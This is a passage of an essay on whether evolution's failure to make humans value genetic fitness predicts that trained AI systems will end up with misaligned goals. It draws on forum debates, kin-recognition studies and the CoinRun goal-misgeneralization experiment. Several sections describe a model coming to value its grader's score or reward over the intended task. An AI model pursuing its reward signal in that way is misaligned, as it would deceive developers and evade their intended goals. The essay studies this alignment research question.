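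People may also refuse an offer because they doubt its terms. One father said he would consider giving up the pleasure of seeing things for ten more children and the money to raise them, but he worried that the operation would damage his spatial reasoning. Anders might refuse for the same reason if he did not trust the surgeon. Soares's offers illustrate well what it would mean to value fitness for its own sake, but they are weaker evidence that people don't value it that way.

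However, the view that people secretly pursue fitness fails even if they can deceive themselves about their motives. A hidden motive increases fitness only if it still affects behaviour. A man with such a motive would still donate sperm, perhaps telling himself that he wanted to help infertile couples. Most men never donate, although some of those who do may have this motive.

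## People who value their children and kin

The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares starts from the fact that a great many men get up at three in the morning for a crying baby, though few apply to sperm banks. According to this reply, selection seems to have got fairly close to its objective in making parents care for their children, so training might get close enough with AI.

### What ordinary parents want

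In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala lists several desires that used to produce surviving children: to have sex, to have children, and to protect and care for children, including other people's. He thinks people want each of these for its own sake. He argues that if selection favoured caring about offspring, we should expect people to try to keep their children alive, and that this prediction is largely correct.

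His figure of 78% for people who have or want children is what remains after subtracting the 22% in a 2022 study who neither had nor wanted any. The year and the 22% match Neal and Neal (2022), in *Prevalence, age of decision, and interpersonal warmth judgements of childfree adults*, who used a survey of 1,500 adults in Michigan from September 2021:

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Has or has had children, including stepchildren and adopted children | 49.62% |
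| Has none and does not want any | 21.64% |
| Has none and does not know whether to plan for any | 9.9% |
| Has none but plans to | 9.58% |
| Has none and plans none, but wishes for them | 5.72% |
| Has none, plans none and is unsure about wishing for them | 3.55% |

About 65% of respondents have children, plan to have them or wish for them. Sotala's 78% also includes the 13% who were unsure. Even 65% may be too high, because nobody asked the parents whether they had wanted their children. Among women under 40 without children, 37% planned to have some, 30% did not want any and 27% were undecided. The same two researchers repeated the study in *Prevalence, age of decision, and interpersonal warmth judgements of childfree adults: Replication and extensions* (2023), and all their estimates about adults who do not want children held up.

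The survey supports Sotala's claim that most people have or want children, though the majority is smaller than he says and the survey covered one American state during a pandemic. It also counts people who have raised stepchildren as parents, and people who hope to adopt as planning to have children. That is sensible in a study of what people want, but people in either group may have no genetic descendants.

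### People who plan their lives around offspring

Tekofsky made the bolder claim that a minority of people really do pursue inclusive fitness. She disputed Soares's premise in the comments on his October 2022 post, then wrote an essay making her case, *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* (Tekofsky, 2022). (She added "Deprecated" to the title later.) The essay describes people who choose partners purely for their health and promise as parents, and who give up careers that would not fit around a family. She thought such people could be optimizers without feeling like optimizers. She argued that they are rare because, until recently, an interest in sex and some carelessness produced enough children, and that their descendants will take over now that contraception has changed this.

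She also rewrote Soares's offer of brain surgery as a choice of pills, one of which would make people crave exactly the foods that keep them healthy. She expected most people to accept at least one pill. A reader answered that he would take the food pill, but only to lose weight and live longer, and that he had not thought about having more children. As his answer shows, taking the pill is weak evidence that a person values fitness, because good health also serves nearly everything else a person might want.

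In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell extends the claim into the past. He asks what drove the old nobility, "with all their talk of bloodlines and legacies", and notes that "be fruitful and multiply" is an old idea. He says some people today "rather obviously" pursue fitness on purpose, and their genes would spread if the other drives failed too often. James Payor, replying to Pope under Soares's post, likewise thought that our ancestors tracked things like the number of their descendants and their family's power, and that he valued some of these things himself.

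These values are closer to fitness than a taste for music is, but they still differ from it. Suppose a duke with no son adopts a stranger's boy to preserve the family name, rather than let the title pass to his sister's son under another surname. He is choosing an heir with a relatedness of zero over one with a relatedness of 1/4. Tekofsky identified with a bloodline but said that her mediocre eyesight was not part of it, although the genes behind her eyesight count towards her inclusive fitness just as much as the genes behind traits she is proud of. Cannell mentions in a footnote that he is about to have a child, "planned for reasons I cannot fully yet articulate", whereas Anders, the imaginary man who wants only inclusive fitness, could explain that he was having a child to increase it.

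Rob Bensinger tried to separate fitness from what parents usually want for their children by asking whether making children less happy or less stable would ever lead to more grandchildren. Someone who wanted fitness would find such a plan tempting, so it would be odd for them to be revolted by it. The Uppsala families come close to a real case, since the children of large families did worse at school and earned less but left more descendants. Tekofsky replied that parents who invest heavily in a few children may overestimate how many grandchildren this will bring, which would make them bad optimizers but still optimizers. That is possible, but then learning the Uppsala figures should change their plans, as it would change Anders's.

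### Why Tekofsky withdrew the claim

Tekofsky changed her mind after reading the replies, and left the essay up with a note saying she no longer endorsed its title or point. She explained that she had been using the everyday sense of "optimize". In that sense, a student who studies all week but keeps one evening free for her partner is optimizing for grades. A student optimizing in the strict sense would give up that evening unless it helped her grades. Tekofsky had also taken the argument to be that training can never produce inner alignment, and later realized that nobody was claiming this.

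She had also mistakenly written that people would become better at pursuing fitness given a constant environment and a few more generations. A commenter pointed out that this describes what selection does to a population, and that no individual has to be pursuing anything.

The strict sense can seem unfair, because no real creature always finds the best option. The same commenter proposed a better criterion, which is whether someone keeps searching creatively for further ways to increase fitness. People will take an obvious chance to have another child, and they will pull a child out of the path of a falling rock, but hardly anyone keeps trying to invent new ways to spread their genes. Another reader imagined a man of average intelligence who cares only about reproducing but plans poorly. He might sleep with a different woman every night because he has not thought of anything better, but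 if someone told him that donating sperm would produce more babies, he would immediately give up sex to save his sperm.

Tekofsky's best candidate for a real maximizer was a fertility doctor who had secretly used his own sperm on his patients. Gwern replied that there had been several such doctors and none came close to maximizing. As far as he had read, none had lobbied or bribed colleagues to use him as their only donor, or spent noticeable amounts of money on having more offspring. A few million dollars would have paid for a dozen surrogate pregnancies. Gwern thought ordinary incompetence could not explain these omissions, because paying for surrogates takes no skill.

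Tekofsky answered that she had assumed surrogacy was mostly illegal, and that some of the other schemes might have exposed the one that was working. This reasonably explains why the doctors didn't lobby colleagues, but it doesn't explain well why they never paid a surrogate where that was legal. They seem to have had an unusual urge and a convenient way to satisfy it, and an adaptation-executer with strange drives would behave the same way.

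### Four cousins to a child

Tekofsky had a more personal reason for her view. During her first pregnancy she began to experience herself as part of an "intergenerational organism", and her own needs felt less important than those of her bloodline. She found the change disorienting, and it seemed to her so strongly directed toward fitness that denying the connection was plainly wrong.

The commenter who had proposed the better criterion thought the change supported the opposite conclusion, because someone who wanted inclusive fitness would already have cared about her cousins before she became pregnant, in the same way but to a smaller degree. The commenter put the degree at 1/8 for a cousin and 1/16 for a cousin's child. These fractions are relative to the woman herself, whose relatedness to herself is 1. Her child's relatedness to her is 1/2, so a cousin should matter a quarter as much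 as her child, and a cousin's child an eighth as much.

Each cousin counts a quarter as much as the mother's own baby, but a fitness maximizer might still spend the whole day with the baby, because the baby would die without her and the cousins would not. Her choices would differ from a real mother's when the benefits are equal. Suppose a mother can save either her child or five young cousins, all with the same prospects of having families. The cousins are worth 5 × 1/8 = 5/8 and the child is worth 1/2, so a fitness maximizer would let the child die. It is hard to imagine a real parent who would hesitate to save the child.

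People's preferences at least follow the order that fitness maximization predicts. *Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood* cites research finding that adults are more willing to go to jail or donate a kidney for their own child than for a niece or nephew or a friend's child. But parental love alone would produce the same order. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to test whether people treat two nieces as equal to one child, as a fitness maximizer would.

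The timing of Tekofsky's change is more telling. Her relatedness to her cousins had been 1/8 all her life. A fitness maximizer who became pregnant would have new things to do, but not a new kind of concern. Tekofsky's new concern looks like a mother's love for her child, which selection produced because it helped genes spread. As the commenter said, that history "doesn't make them your reasons".

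Thomas Kwa, another reader of Soares's post, mentioned that a woman could persuade her male relatives to donate sperm, an option that only someone interested in *inclusive* fitness would consider. If her brother fathered ten children this way, they would add 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 to her inclusive fitness, as much as five children of her own. Plenty of women want a large family, but presumably few of them have asked their brothers to do this.

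### How people recognize their kin

People can't see relatedness directly, so selection could only give them ways of guessing it. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) tested two cues people might use to recognize siblings. An older child sees her mother caring for a newborn, which for our ancestors was a very good sign that the baby was a sibling. A younger child was not there when the older ones were born, so she has to rely on how long they live together while growing up.

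More than 600 people took part in the studies. In the altruism study, 154 people aged 16 to 21 answered questions about 287 siblings. They reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. The researchers added the two answers to get a score from 0 to 16. They counted participants as having had the newborn cue if they had lived with the sibling from its birth and were certain that they shared a biological mother.

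Without the newborn cue, people were more altruistic towards siblings they had lived with for longer, with a correlation of 0.41. With the cue, the correlation was only 0.05, and altruism was high however long they had lived together (8.49 on average, compared with 6.97 without the cue). Living in the same home for roughly 14 to 18 years had the same effect as the cue. If familiarity simply made people fonder of each other, the years together should have mattered in both groups.

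Other participants said how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or how wrong they considered incest between other people. Their answers depended on the two cues in much the same way. Lieberman and colleagues infer that the brain computes a "kinship index" for each familiar person, an estimate of relatedness that affects both generosity and sexual aversion.

If they are right, people have an explicit representation of one term in Hamilton's rule. The evidence is indirect, consisting of correlations between childhoods and questionnaire answers, but it should make us wary of saying that selection put nothing about fitness into human heads. Still, an estimate of relatedness is much less than a representation of inclusive fitness. The index guides whom a woman helps and whom she avoids as a partner. It does not add up those people's future children or lead her to look for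 ways of producing more.

The cues can also mislead people who know the facts. Participants reported on 22 older siblings whom they knew to be step-siblings or adopted, and again they were more altruistic towards those they had lived with for longer (a correlation of 0.38). For altruism, Lieberman and colleagues go too far in concluding that the cues prevail when they conflict with beliefs. With only 22 pairs, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.69. And among younger siblings in general, beliefs about relatedness predicted altruism even with time together held constant (a partial correlation of 0.29), while time together predicted little with beliefs held constant (0.12). Sexual aversion followed the cues much more than the beliefs. When people decide whom to help, then, they seem to draw on both what they know and whom they grew up with, whereas Anders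 would ignore his childhood once he had seen a reliable genetic test.

### Stepchildren, adopted children and children without genomes

Evidence from blended families also suggests that living together can partly substitute for relatedness in forming sibling bonds. Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020), in *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, asked 196 people to describe their childhood relationships with full, half and step-siblings. Closer relatedness went with better relationships only among siblings who had not lived together. Among those who had, relatedness made no difference to overall quality, although full siblings remembered more conflict, perhaps because they had competed for the same two parents. The study shows little about step-siblings, who accounted for only 21 of the 330 relationships.

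Parents seem to distinguish more sharply, since participants' answers suggested that mothers and fathers had each favoured their own biological children. Gyuris and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a polygynous Mormon community that expected children to treat full and half-siblings alike. As adults, they nevertheless felt closer to their full siblings and gave them more money and more help with childcare. Valuing fitness could explain this preference, but so could Lieberman's cues, because these half-siblings had different mothers.

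Real relatives may get less help when the usual cues of kinship are missing. *Family ties*, a study of aid between households, found less aid between people related through an affair. Children from affairs usually live with their mothers, so the father's relatives have few chances to come to see them as kin. The father's wife also has reasons to discourage help for such a child. Both explanations fit what people at the field site said, and in both, the people who get less help are as closely related genetically as other kin of the same degree.

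Adoption is the simplest counterexample to the idea that parental love is a desire for fitness. Parents who adopt an unrelated child may devote twenty years to raising it without adding anything to their inclusive fitness. A woman who becomes pregnant with a donated egg likewise gives birth to and raises a child who inherits none of her genes. Many people would rather have a genetic child, and some go through years of treatment to have one, so genes matter to them somewhat. But a fitness maximizer would not accept an unrelated child as second best, because raising one would add nothing to his fitness.

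Soares asked about a more extreme case, in which children give up their genomes for silicon, and his readers disagreed about it. Tekofsky said she would accept silicon as long as it preserved the continuity of her line, which depends on the information in the genome. A father said he cared very much about genomes and did not believe people could exist without them. Others, like Turner, doubted that fitness has to involve DNA.

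Silicon is a confusing example because it might preserve the information. A clearer example is a doctor who replaces every gene in a sleeping child with a stranger's, without changing her face, memories or character. Her parents' relatedness to her falls from 1/2 to 0. Anders would react as if she had died and plan to have another child. I suspect most parents would be furious with the doctor but keep caring for her as before.

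### Whether a partial match is enough

Parents love their children rather than fitness. Soares accepts this and says it is compatible with his claim. The remaining question is whether a goal this close to the objective would be good enough in an AI.

One early reader of *AGI Ruin* commented that if natural selection had feelings, it might not be maximally happy with modern humans, but it wouldn't call them a disaster either, since there are billions of them. If people spread across the galaxy mostly as computer emulations, and only 0.001% of all thinking beings kept some human DNA out of nostalgia, there would still be far more copies of it than the Neanderthals ever had of theirs. An opponent asked why selection would be satisfied with seven billion people and not with one million. That is a good question, because selection has no level that counts as enough, but people do have one. For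 us, the difference between a disappointing future and extinction is enormous, and the reader's main claim was that hard work on AI has a significant chance of avoiding the disaster.

Soares doubts that the middle ground is stable, because he expects small mismatches to grow under strong optimization. Turner replied that this seems to prove too much. He imagined a copy of himself who also values coffee at $40 a month and endorses this on reflection, and asked whether the two of them would become badly misaligned as soon as one "starts really optimizing". If Soares's argument works for any mismatch, it should apply here, but Turner would presumably be happy to put his copy in charge of a great deal.

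Both can be right, because whether a mismatch grows or stays small depends on the shape of the goals. Suppose an AI divides its resources between what people want, g, and some odd goal of its own, s, with weights of 49 and 51. If it maximizes 49g + 51s, each unit of resources adds more to the total when it goes to the odd goal, so people get nothing. If it maximizes 49 ln g + 51 ln s, with the same weights but with each doubling of either amount adding as much as the last, people get 49%. The mismatch in Turner's coffee example is milder still, because a copy with a trillion dollars would still spend only $40 a month on coffee.

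The human desire for children also levels off. Parents who become ten times richer don't usually have ten times as many children, and they spend most of the extra money on other things. An AI that wanted flourishing people the way parents want children might therefore look after a modest number of them very well and use the rest of the galaxy for something else. Yudkowsky's optimistic readers could point out that nobody died in this outcome, but Soares could still object that nearly all the potential value was lost.

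One commenter on Sotala's essay compared an AI's goals and ours to two arrows. The commenter said that no AI will point in exactly our direction, so we should look at how far it moves the world in the direction we want. If the arrows are 10 degrees apart, 98% of the AI's movement counts as progress. A more powerful AI moves further off course, but it also makes more progress. This comparison is helpful as long as the angle stays the same. Soares worries that it won't, and human history gives him some support, since the desire for sex was much more closely aligned with reproduction before contraception than it is now.

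The desire to look after children has lasted better as human abilities have grown, and Sotala bases his conclusion on it. He thinks that training an AI to care about human values is more like selecting humans to care about their offspring than selecting them for fitness. When people choose not to have children, he says, they are acting on other desires that selection also gave them. An AI trained only on human values would have no such competing desires, so its goal might last even better. He calls this weak evidence and warns against drawing strong conclusions from the analogy.

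Sotala's argument has two problems. The first, which TekhneMakre also found in Cannell's score, is that Sotala picks out caring for offspring as the target after seeing that it lasted, though nearly every evolved drive has lasted, including the taste for sugar. The second is that selection favoured people whose children survived, whatever their motives, and love happened to be a reliable way of keeping children alive. A designer who can only score what an AI does is in a similar position. She may want an AI that cares about people and reward it for caring behaviour, but other motives could produce the same behaviour while she is watching.

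Tekofsky pointed out that selection still acts on humans, so if contraception weakens the link between sex and children, people who want children for their own sake will leave more descendants, and the desire will spread. Kwa replied that an AGI might face no comparable pressure. If its motives turned out to be slightly wrong after its designers had lost the ability to retrain it, nothing would correct them.

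## Why humans had no concept of fitness, and whether the reason applies to AI training

How likely an AGI is to end up with the wrong motives depends partly on why humans didn't end up wanting fitness. If the reason is that every limited search finds proxies first, gradient descent should leave AIs with proxies too. If the reason is that nobody in the Pleistocene could think about fitness, we can infer much less from human evolution about a model trained on thousands of biology textbooks.

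### The order of the search

Yudkowsky's explanation is that a search finds solutions that score well before it finds solutions that aim at the score. Natural selection works this way because, apart from luck, a new gene variant spreads only if it immediately helps its carriers. Selection doesn't preserve a variant for being useful alongside others that don't exist yet.

A desire for fitness needs several parts, such as a concept of fitness, an ability to plan decades ahead, and a connection that makes the concept motivating. Suppose each of these three parts arises by mutation in one birth in 100,000 and does nothing by itself. A baby would then have all three by chance once in 10^15 births, which is thousands of times the number of people who have ever lived.

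This calculation is too harsh, because planning is useful for many other things and did evolve. But by the time human ancestors could plan, hunger, lust and love for children were presumably already leading them to have most of the offspring they could. Adding a faint wish for fitness to these drives would have led to few additional offspring.

Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so it should favour whatever improves performance soonest, but what that is depends on what the network already contains. The tomato robot learned to reach for red things first because it started with no idea of ripeness or points. A language model learns to predict a large amount of text before anyone rewards it for good behaviour, and by then it has concepts of honesty, helpfulness and exam marks. Connecting one of these concepts to its behaviour may take a smaller change than building a new proxy. Yudkowsky's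 explanation could therefore be right about people and still predict something different for language models.

### Pope's two levels

Pope's 2022 essay, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, gives a more specific cause. Selection works on the genome, which contains instructions for building a brain that learns, not a list of things to want. Those instructions include reward circuitry that responds to things like sugar and injury. Selection could influence human values only by adjusting the brain's learning and reward systems. Identical twins who grow up in different countries have nearly the same systems, but they may love different foods and worship different gods.

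Values then form within a lifetime. In a private message that Pope quotes, Turner suggests that when a reward arrives, the brain strengthens the thoughts that seem to have led to it. A girl who finds honey in a hollow tree will then think more readily of honey and hollow trees, and in time may want honey for its own sake. On this view, she can't come to value something she never thinks about.

Nobody in the Pleistocene thought about inclusive fitness. People knew nothing about genes, and Hamilton did not define inclusive fitness until 1964. So nobody valued it more than anyone else did, and selection cannot act on a trait that doesn't vary. Pope also quotes *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper on inner alignment, which argues that the genome would have had to specify much more to produce a desire for fitness than a desire for food. A desire for food needs only a short description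 because the senses supply plenty of information about food. Our ancestors could not sense DNA, so the genome would have had to contain a whole model of heredity.

Even someone who had a concept of fitness would have struggled to learn to value it. In a comment on Soares's October 2022 post, Pope pointed out that differences in fitness take very long to appear compared with the rewards that people learn from. Honey tastes sweet within a second, but a woman who nurses her sister through an illness may have several more great-nieces forty years later, with no reward that reinforces the thought that made her help. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) estimates that a brain updates at least twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, during which selection takes one step.

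People acquired the concept of fitness only in the twentieth century. Selection had already tuned their reward circuitry around things like honey and babies, so they would have come to value fitness only if that circuitry happened to favour it too. Pope compares this to steering a plane to a particular airport by choosing the shape of its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is. He concludes that people would have failed to value fitness even if inner alignment were easy in machine learning.

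If Pope is right, the human case should hardly change anyone's expectations about AI. Counting evolution as one failed run lowered the expected value of p, the share of training runs that produce an AI that pursues its loss in new conditions, from 1/2 to 1/3. But on his account, evolution would have failed whatever p is, so the expected value stays at 1/2. Someone who thinks his account is 80% likely to be right, and otherwise counts the failure in full, would lower the expected value only to about 0.48.

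Pope also denies that the move from the savanna to the modern world was the kind of distribution shift that worries Yudkowsky. Each generation learns its values afresh, so ancient and modern people come from different training runs. This is mostly right, but some changes happen fast enough to affect people whose values have already formed. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and millions of women who had grown up without it were soon taking it. They were already trained when their conditions changed, but their values seem to have survived fairly well, since many of them had presumably already wanted both sex and a small family.

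### Blind search and grandchildren

Payor replied to Pope that gradient descent is as blind as selection. It has no separate module of values to work on, and makes whatever small changes improve the score. Payor expected the result to be tangled and to stay that way through later training. As possible evidence, he mentioned that language models trained only to continue a text are hard to retrain to fill a gap in the middle, although models trained to do this from the beginning learn it easily. A model that gets its values late in training might have similar trouble.

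Pope answered that the number of levels matters more than blindness. Selection shapes a learner, which then acquires values, whereas gradient descent changes the network's values and thinking directly. Payor's description of gradient descent may still be accurate. But if Pope is right about the cause of human motives, those motives are little help in deciding whether it is, and researchers would have to study networks to find out.

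Payor also objected that our ancestors did have notions of family power and of having many descendants. Pope agreed that they had ideas close to fitness, and added that people today are more likely to value those ideas than fitness itself. His account predicts this, since rewards could attach to ideas people had.

Grandchildren are a harder case for Pope's argument. A commenter on another essay with a similar argument pointed out that people have always known what grandchildren are. The commenter claimed that someone whose only motive was to have as many grandchildren as possible would be fitter than someone with the usual mix of motives, certainly now and probably in the past. Yet the commenter liked the idea of two grandchildren only slightly more than none, disliked the idea of a hundred, and mostly wanted to read books in peace. If the main obstacle to a desire for fitness was that people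 had no concept of it, selection should have given them an overwhelming desire for grandchildren, which is a much better proxy for fitness than a taste for honey.

The commenter suggested several other obstacles: long-range planning takes effort, our ancestors may not have been clever enough for it, selection tends to reuse existing parts, and genes influence goals in complicated ways. Most of these apply to AI to some degree. The last applies less, because there are fewer steps between a network's weights and its concepts than between a gene and a thought. The commenter therefore expected training to give AIs fragile proxies for the intended goal, though perhaps slightly better than the proxies people have for fitness.

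The essay's author replied that a concept is necessary but not sufficient. It would also have required that people used the concept to make plans, that those plans succeeded, and that some genes strengthened the habit. Perhaps planning for grandchildren didn't work well enough. The author admitted that on this reading the theory fits the evidence but doesn't necessarily explain it better than rival theories.

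*The evolution argument sucks* proposes a simpler answer, which it calls speculative. Selection could easily have made people more obsessed with babies but didn't, which suggests that a stronger obsession had drawbacks. A father who thought only of grandchildren might have pushed his daughters into bearing children too young, or neglected the friends who would feed the family in a bad year. If so, the usual mixture of motives was close to the best one for the Pleistocene, and the commenter is wrong about the past. This seems hard to check now.

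Feedback also comes much later for grandchildren than for honey. A person's first grandchild usually arrives after most of the decisions that affect how many they will have, so the reward has little chance to shape those decisions. Part of Pope's account therefore still holds, but the explanation is the late feedback rather than the missing concept. What we expect of AI should then depend on how long the feedback takes. Developers can score a short answer within seconds, but if they train a model to run a business for a year, the profits will arrive long after the choices that produced them.

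Late feedback doesn't rule out distant goals. In a discussion of Pope's argument, one reader mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who seems to care a great deal about wasting resources over astronomical stretches of time. He can't have been rewarded for preventing that waste. Another reader answered that people acquire such goals from culture, which took thousands of years to produce the idea of a long future that we might affect. Developers can avoid that delay by training a model to imitate people who already think this way.

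### The information bottleneck

Yudkowsky dismissed such objections in advance because only evolution had produced a general intelligence. He did not argue that the information bottleneck was unimportant. His reason was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because gradient descent has since produced systems with very broad abilities, and researchers can study their motives directly. Pope originally gave evolution about 4% of the weight in his thinking about how training shapes values, and human learning about 60%, but he later added a note saying he had shifted a lot of weight to results from machine learning.

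A small genome can carry a lot of skill despite the bottleneck. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory reports an estimate that the structure of the brain's cortex could hold about 280 terabytes, more than 370,000 times the genome's 750 megabytes. But researchers there developed an algorithm that compresses a network into a short description, roughly as a genome might do for a brain. Without any training, it recognized images almost as well as leading AI systems and played Space Invaders respectably.

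So lack of space is probably not the whole reason that people have no innate desire for fitness. The genome also has no direct access to what a brain will learn, so it cannot simply attach a reward to a learned concept. Selection can overcome this when there is a reliable cue, such as growing up in the same home, which indicates that two people are siblings. Nothing a hunter-gatherer could see or hear was a comparable cue to inclusive fitness as a whole.

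| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the process changes | The genome, about 750 megabytes | Billions or trillions of weights |
| How often feedback comes | Once a generation | After every batch of text or scored answers |
| Who chooses the environment | Nobody | Developers, who pick the texts, tasks and graders |
| Whether the target concept is available | No, inclusive fitness had no definition until 1964 | Usually, because the model meets it in text before reinforcement learning |

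More frequent feedback gives developers more control over behaviour, but they still can't tell from it which motive is producing the behaviour. Choosing the environment helps only with situations developers can think of and safely create. The last difference matters most for Pope, because rewards can attach to a concept that the model already has.

### Children, dogs and a demigod

Pope prefers to compare AI training to the way a person learns, because there are billions of people to study and learning changes their brains directly. He says that someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not wipe them out after gaining enormous power. But he doesn't think people are inner-aligned with their own reward circuitry. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless reward and killed a member of their family, because they have come to value that person. So this comparison supports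 the narrow claim in item 16 that the training signal shapes values without becoming what is valued. Pope disagrees with Yudkowsky about how alien the resulting values will be.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, use the same comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to attack Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that selection has only coarse control over behaviour because it can act only through genes, and they compare it to designing an algorithm that then trains a network. Unexpected quirks in that network would be unsurprising, but they would reveal little about networks that people train directly. In their view, "You do get what you train for", because a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely agree.

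The example is weaker than it looks because it shows that upbringing predicts beliefs in the society that provided the upbringing, whereas step 5 of Yudkowsky's argument is about new conditions. Even in medieval Europe, bankers who had learned that the Church condemned usury had also learned that it was profitable, and they hid interest in the exchange rates of currency contracts. Barnett and colleagues make a stronger objection when they complain that the book relies on parables where it could have used evidence from existing models. Some readers answered that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are much more capable, so its absence today proves little. That may be true, but then today's models can't do much to confirm the theory either.

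Breeding also differs from natural selection in that someone chooses what counts as success. The essay that proposed selective breeding as a better analogy uses dogs as its main example. Over about ten thousand years, dogs have developed lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Like breeders, AI developers choose both the surroundings and the criterion for success. They can also reward behaviour that no human upbringing would reliably reward, whereas a child's brain may make bullying feel good even if the parents disapprove.

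Its author doesn't treat dogs as proof of safety, and imagines superintelligent dogs replacing people with better owners. Choosing a reward is also different from choosing what the animal learns from it. An owner who gives a dog a biscuit to stop it barking teaches it to bark. Gradient descent has one advantage over breeding here, because a language model can describe in detail what people want from a companion, while a breeder cannot give a dog that idea.

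Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide but draws a more worrying lesson. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, his January 2025 review of the debate, he replaces selection with an imaginary demigod called Ev. She designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high inclusive fitness. She writes the brain's learning algorithm, chooses its innate drives, tests her humans in Africa and then leaves them alone. Ev represents the developers of an AGI, and a human lifetime represents the AGI's training.

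When Ev returns in 2025, people still like sugar and sex, but they also play video games indoors, consult horoscopes and take Ozempic to suppress the hunger drive she deliberately installed. Byrnes notes that many modern inventions, such as ice cream and fentanyl, satisfy innate drives more directly than anything in Ev's tests did. People may not want such things in advance (he doesn't want cocaine), but he thinks cultures often drift toward them. He infers that an AGI might also surprise its developers, because an AI that keeps inventing things keeps changing its own conditions.

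Ev deliberately designs the learning process, which removes the level of selection that Pope objects to. But as Byrnes says, nobody in Ev's test population knew what inclusive fitness was. A closer match for a language model would be a population that had read a library of genetics before Ev switched on its drives, and we don't know how that population would have turned out.

Ev also stayed away for 100,000 years, which no sensible developer would do. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a difference, but he doubts that people will keep up with AIs that make discoveries on their own. He also doesn't expect testing to settle the matter beforehand, because he has watched humans all his life and is still very unsure what humanity will be like in the far future.

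Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, brings back Pope's two levels by comparing gradient descent to evolution and human learning to in-context learning. In in-context learning, a model learns from the text it is processing while its weights stay fixed. A model that works on one problem for weeks might learn a great deal this way.

According to Pope, repeating the human case would take an inner learner whose own objective ignores human values, about a billion times more optimization for that learner than for the outer process, and no supervision. One commenter thought that models which reason at great length about hard problems nearly meet these conditions, but that seems too strong, since developers can read much of the reasoning and stop it. Models will come closer to the human case as they do more of their learning after training. Even then, their weights can carry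 concepts of human values into that later learning, whereas the genome could not pass on a concept of fitness.

### Knowing and caring

Carlsmith thinks AI motives may be less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and concept availability is one of his main reasons. Models train on so much human writing that they have to learn early what people mean by honesty and harmlessness. He thinks this makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' motives.

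Carlsmith accepts that a model can know what honesty is without caring about it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a similar example in its online companion, that a model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Biologists who understand inclusive fitness rarely come to want it, perhaps because nothing in their lives rewards them for thinking about it and then having more relatives. A model in training differs because developers can reward it for honest answers as often as they like after it has learned what honesty is.

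Carlsmith adds that simple training methods have made models behave well in many situations that differ somewhat from their training. He complains that people who worry about AI often count every strange incident as evidence and ignore the far more common cases where nothing strange happens. He still finds it plausible that a full understanding of today's models would reveal quite alien motives. Some of the models' private reasoning that researchers have published gives him that impression.

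A model's training text covers rewards as well as honesty, in research papers on reinforcement learning, advice on passing exams and stories about employees who cheat to meet sales targets. When a model gives an honest answer and the grader approves, training may strengthen its concern for honesty, its interest in the grader's approval, or both. Because the model has both concepts, it could equally come to value what its developers intended or the score.

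Suppose the tomato robot has read widely and then fills 1,000 crates in training. For 990 of them, the counter gives points only for ripe tomatoes. For the other ten, it also counts red plastic balls left among the plants. A robot that cares about points picks up the balls and scores slightly more than one that cares about ripeness and leaves them alone, so training favours the robot that cares about points. Without those ten crates, the rewards would favour neither motive.

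In item 20 of MIRI's edition of the list, Yudkowsky argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns exactly what they reward will learn the errors too. This is a problem for anyone who finds Pope's account reassuring. If people failed to pursue fitness because they had no concept of it, a model that understands its own training doesn't face that obstacle and could come to pursue its reward. Item 16 would then be a poor guide to such a model, but according to item 18, its developers would be no safer.

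## What trained AI systems have learned about their own reward

By 2026 several research groups had tested whether AI systems come to pursue their reward, so we no longer have to rely on analogies alone. But "reward" is a loose word here, so it helps to separate four things:

| | Tomato robot | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task | Crates of ripe tomatoes | Code that does what the user asked for |
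| Grader | The points counter | A program that runs tests on the code |
| Reward signal | The number of points | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 |
| Loss | A formula that combines the points with the probability of the robot's actions | A formula that combines the 1 or 0 with the probability of the model's answer |

One simple loss for reinforcement learning is −G ln p, where p is the probability the robot gave to the action it took and G is the number of points that followed. After an action that earned points, lowering the loss means raising p, so the robot will take that action more often. But the loss is a poor measure of success. A robot that earned no points all day would have a loss of 0, the lowest possible value if points are never negative. It would be strange for a system to want this number to be small, and researchers don't look for systems that do. If Yudkowsky meant the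 loss this literally, item 16 would be true but unimportant. It matters as a claim about the reward signal or the grader that produces it.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on missed objectives used CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a route, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

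Then the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

An agent that only runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a program that only ran and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels, while an agent with the standard training got it in 59.13%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

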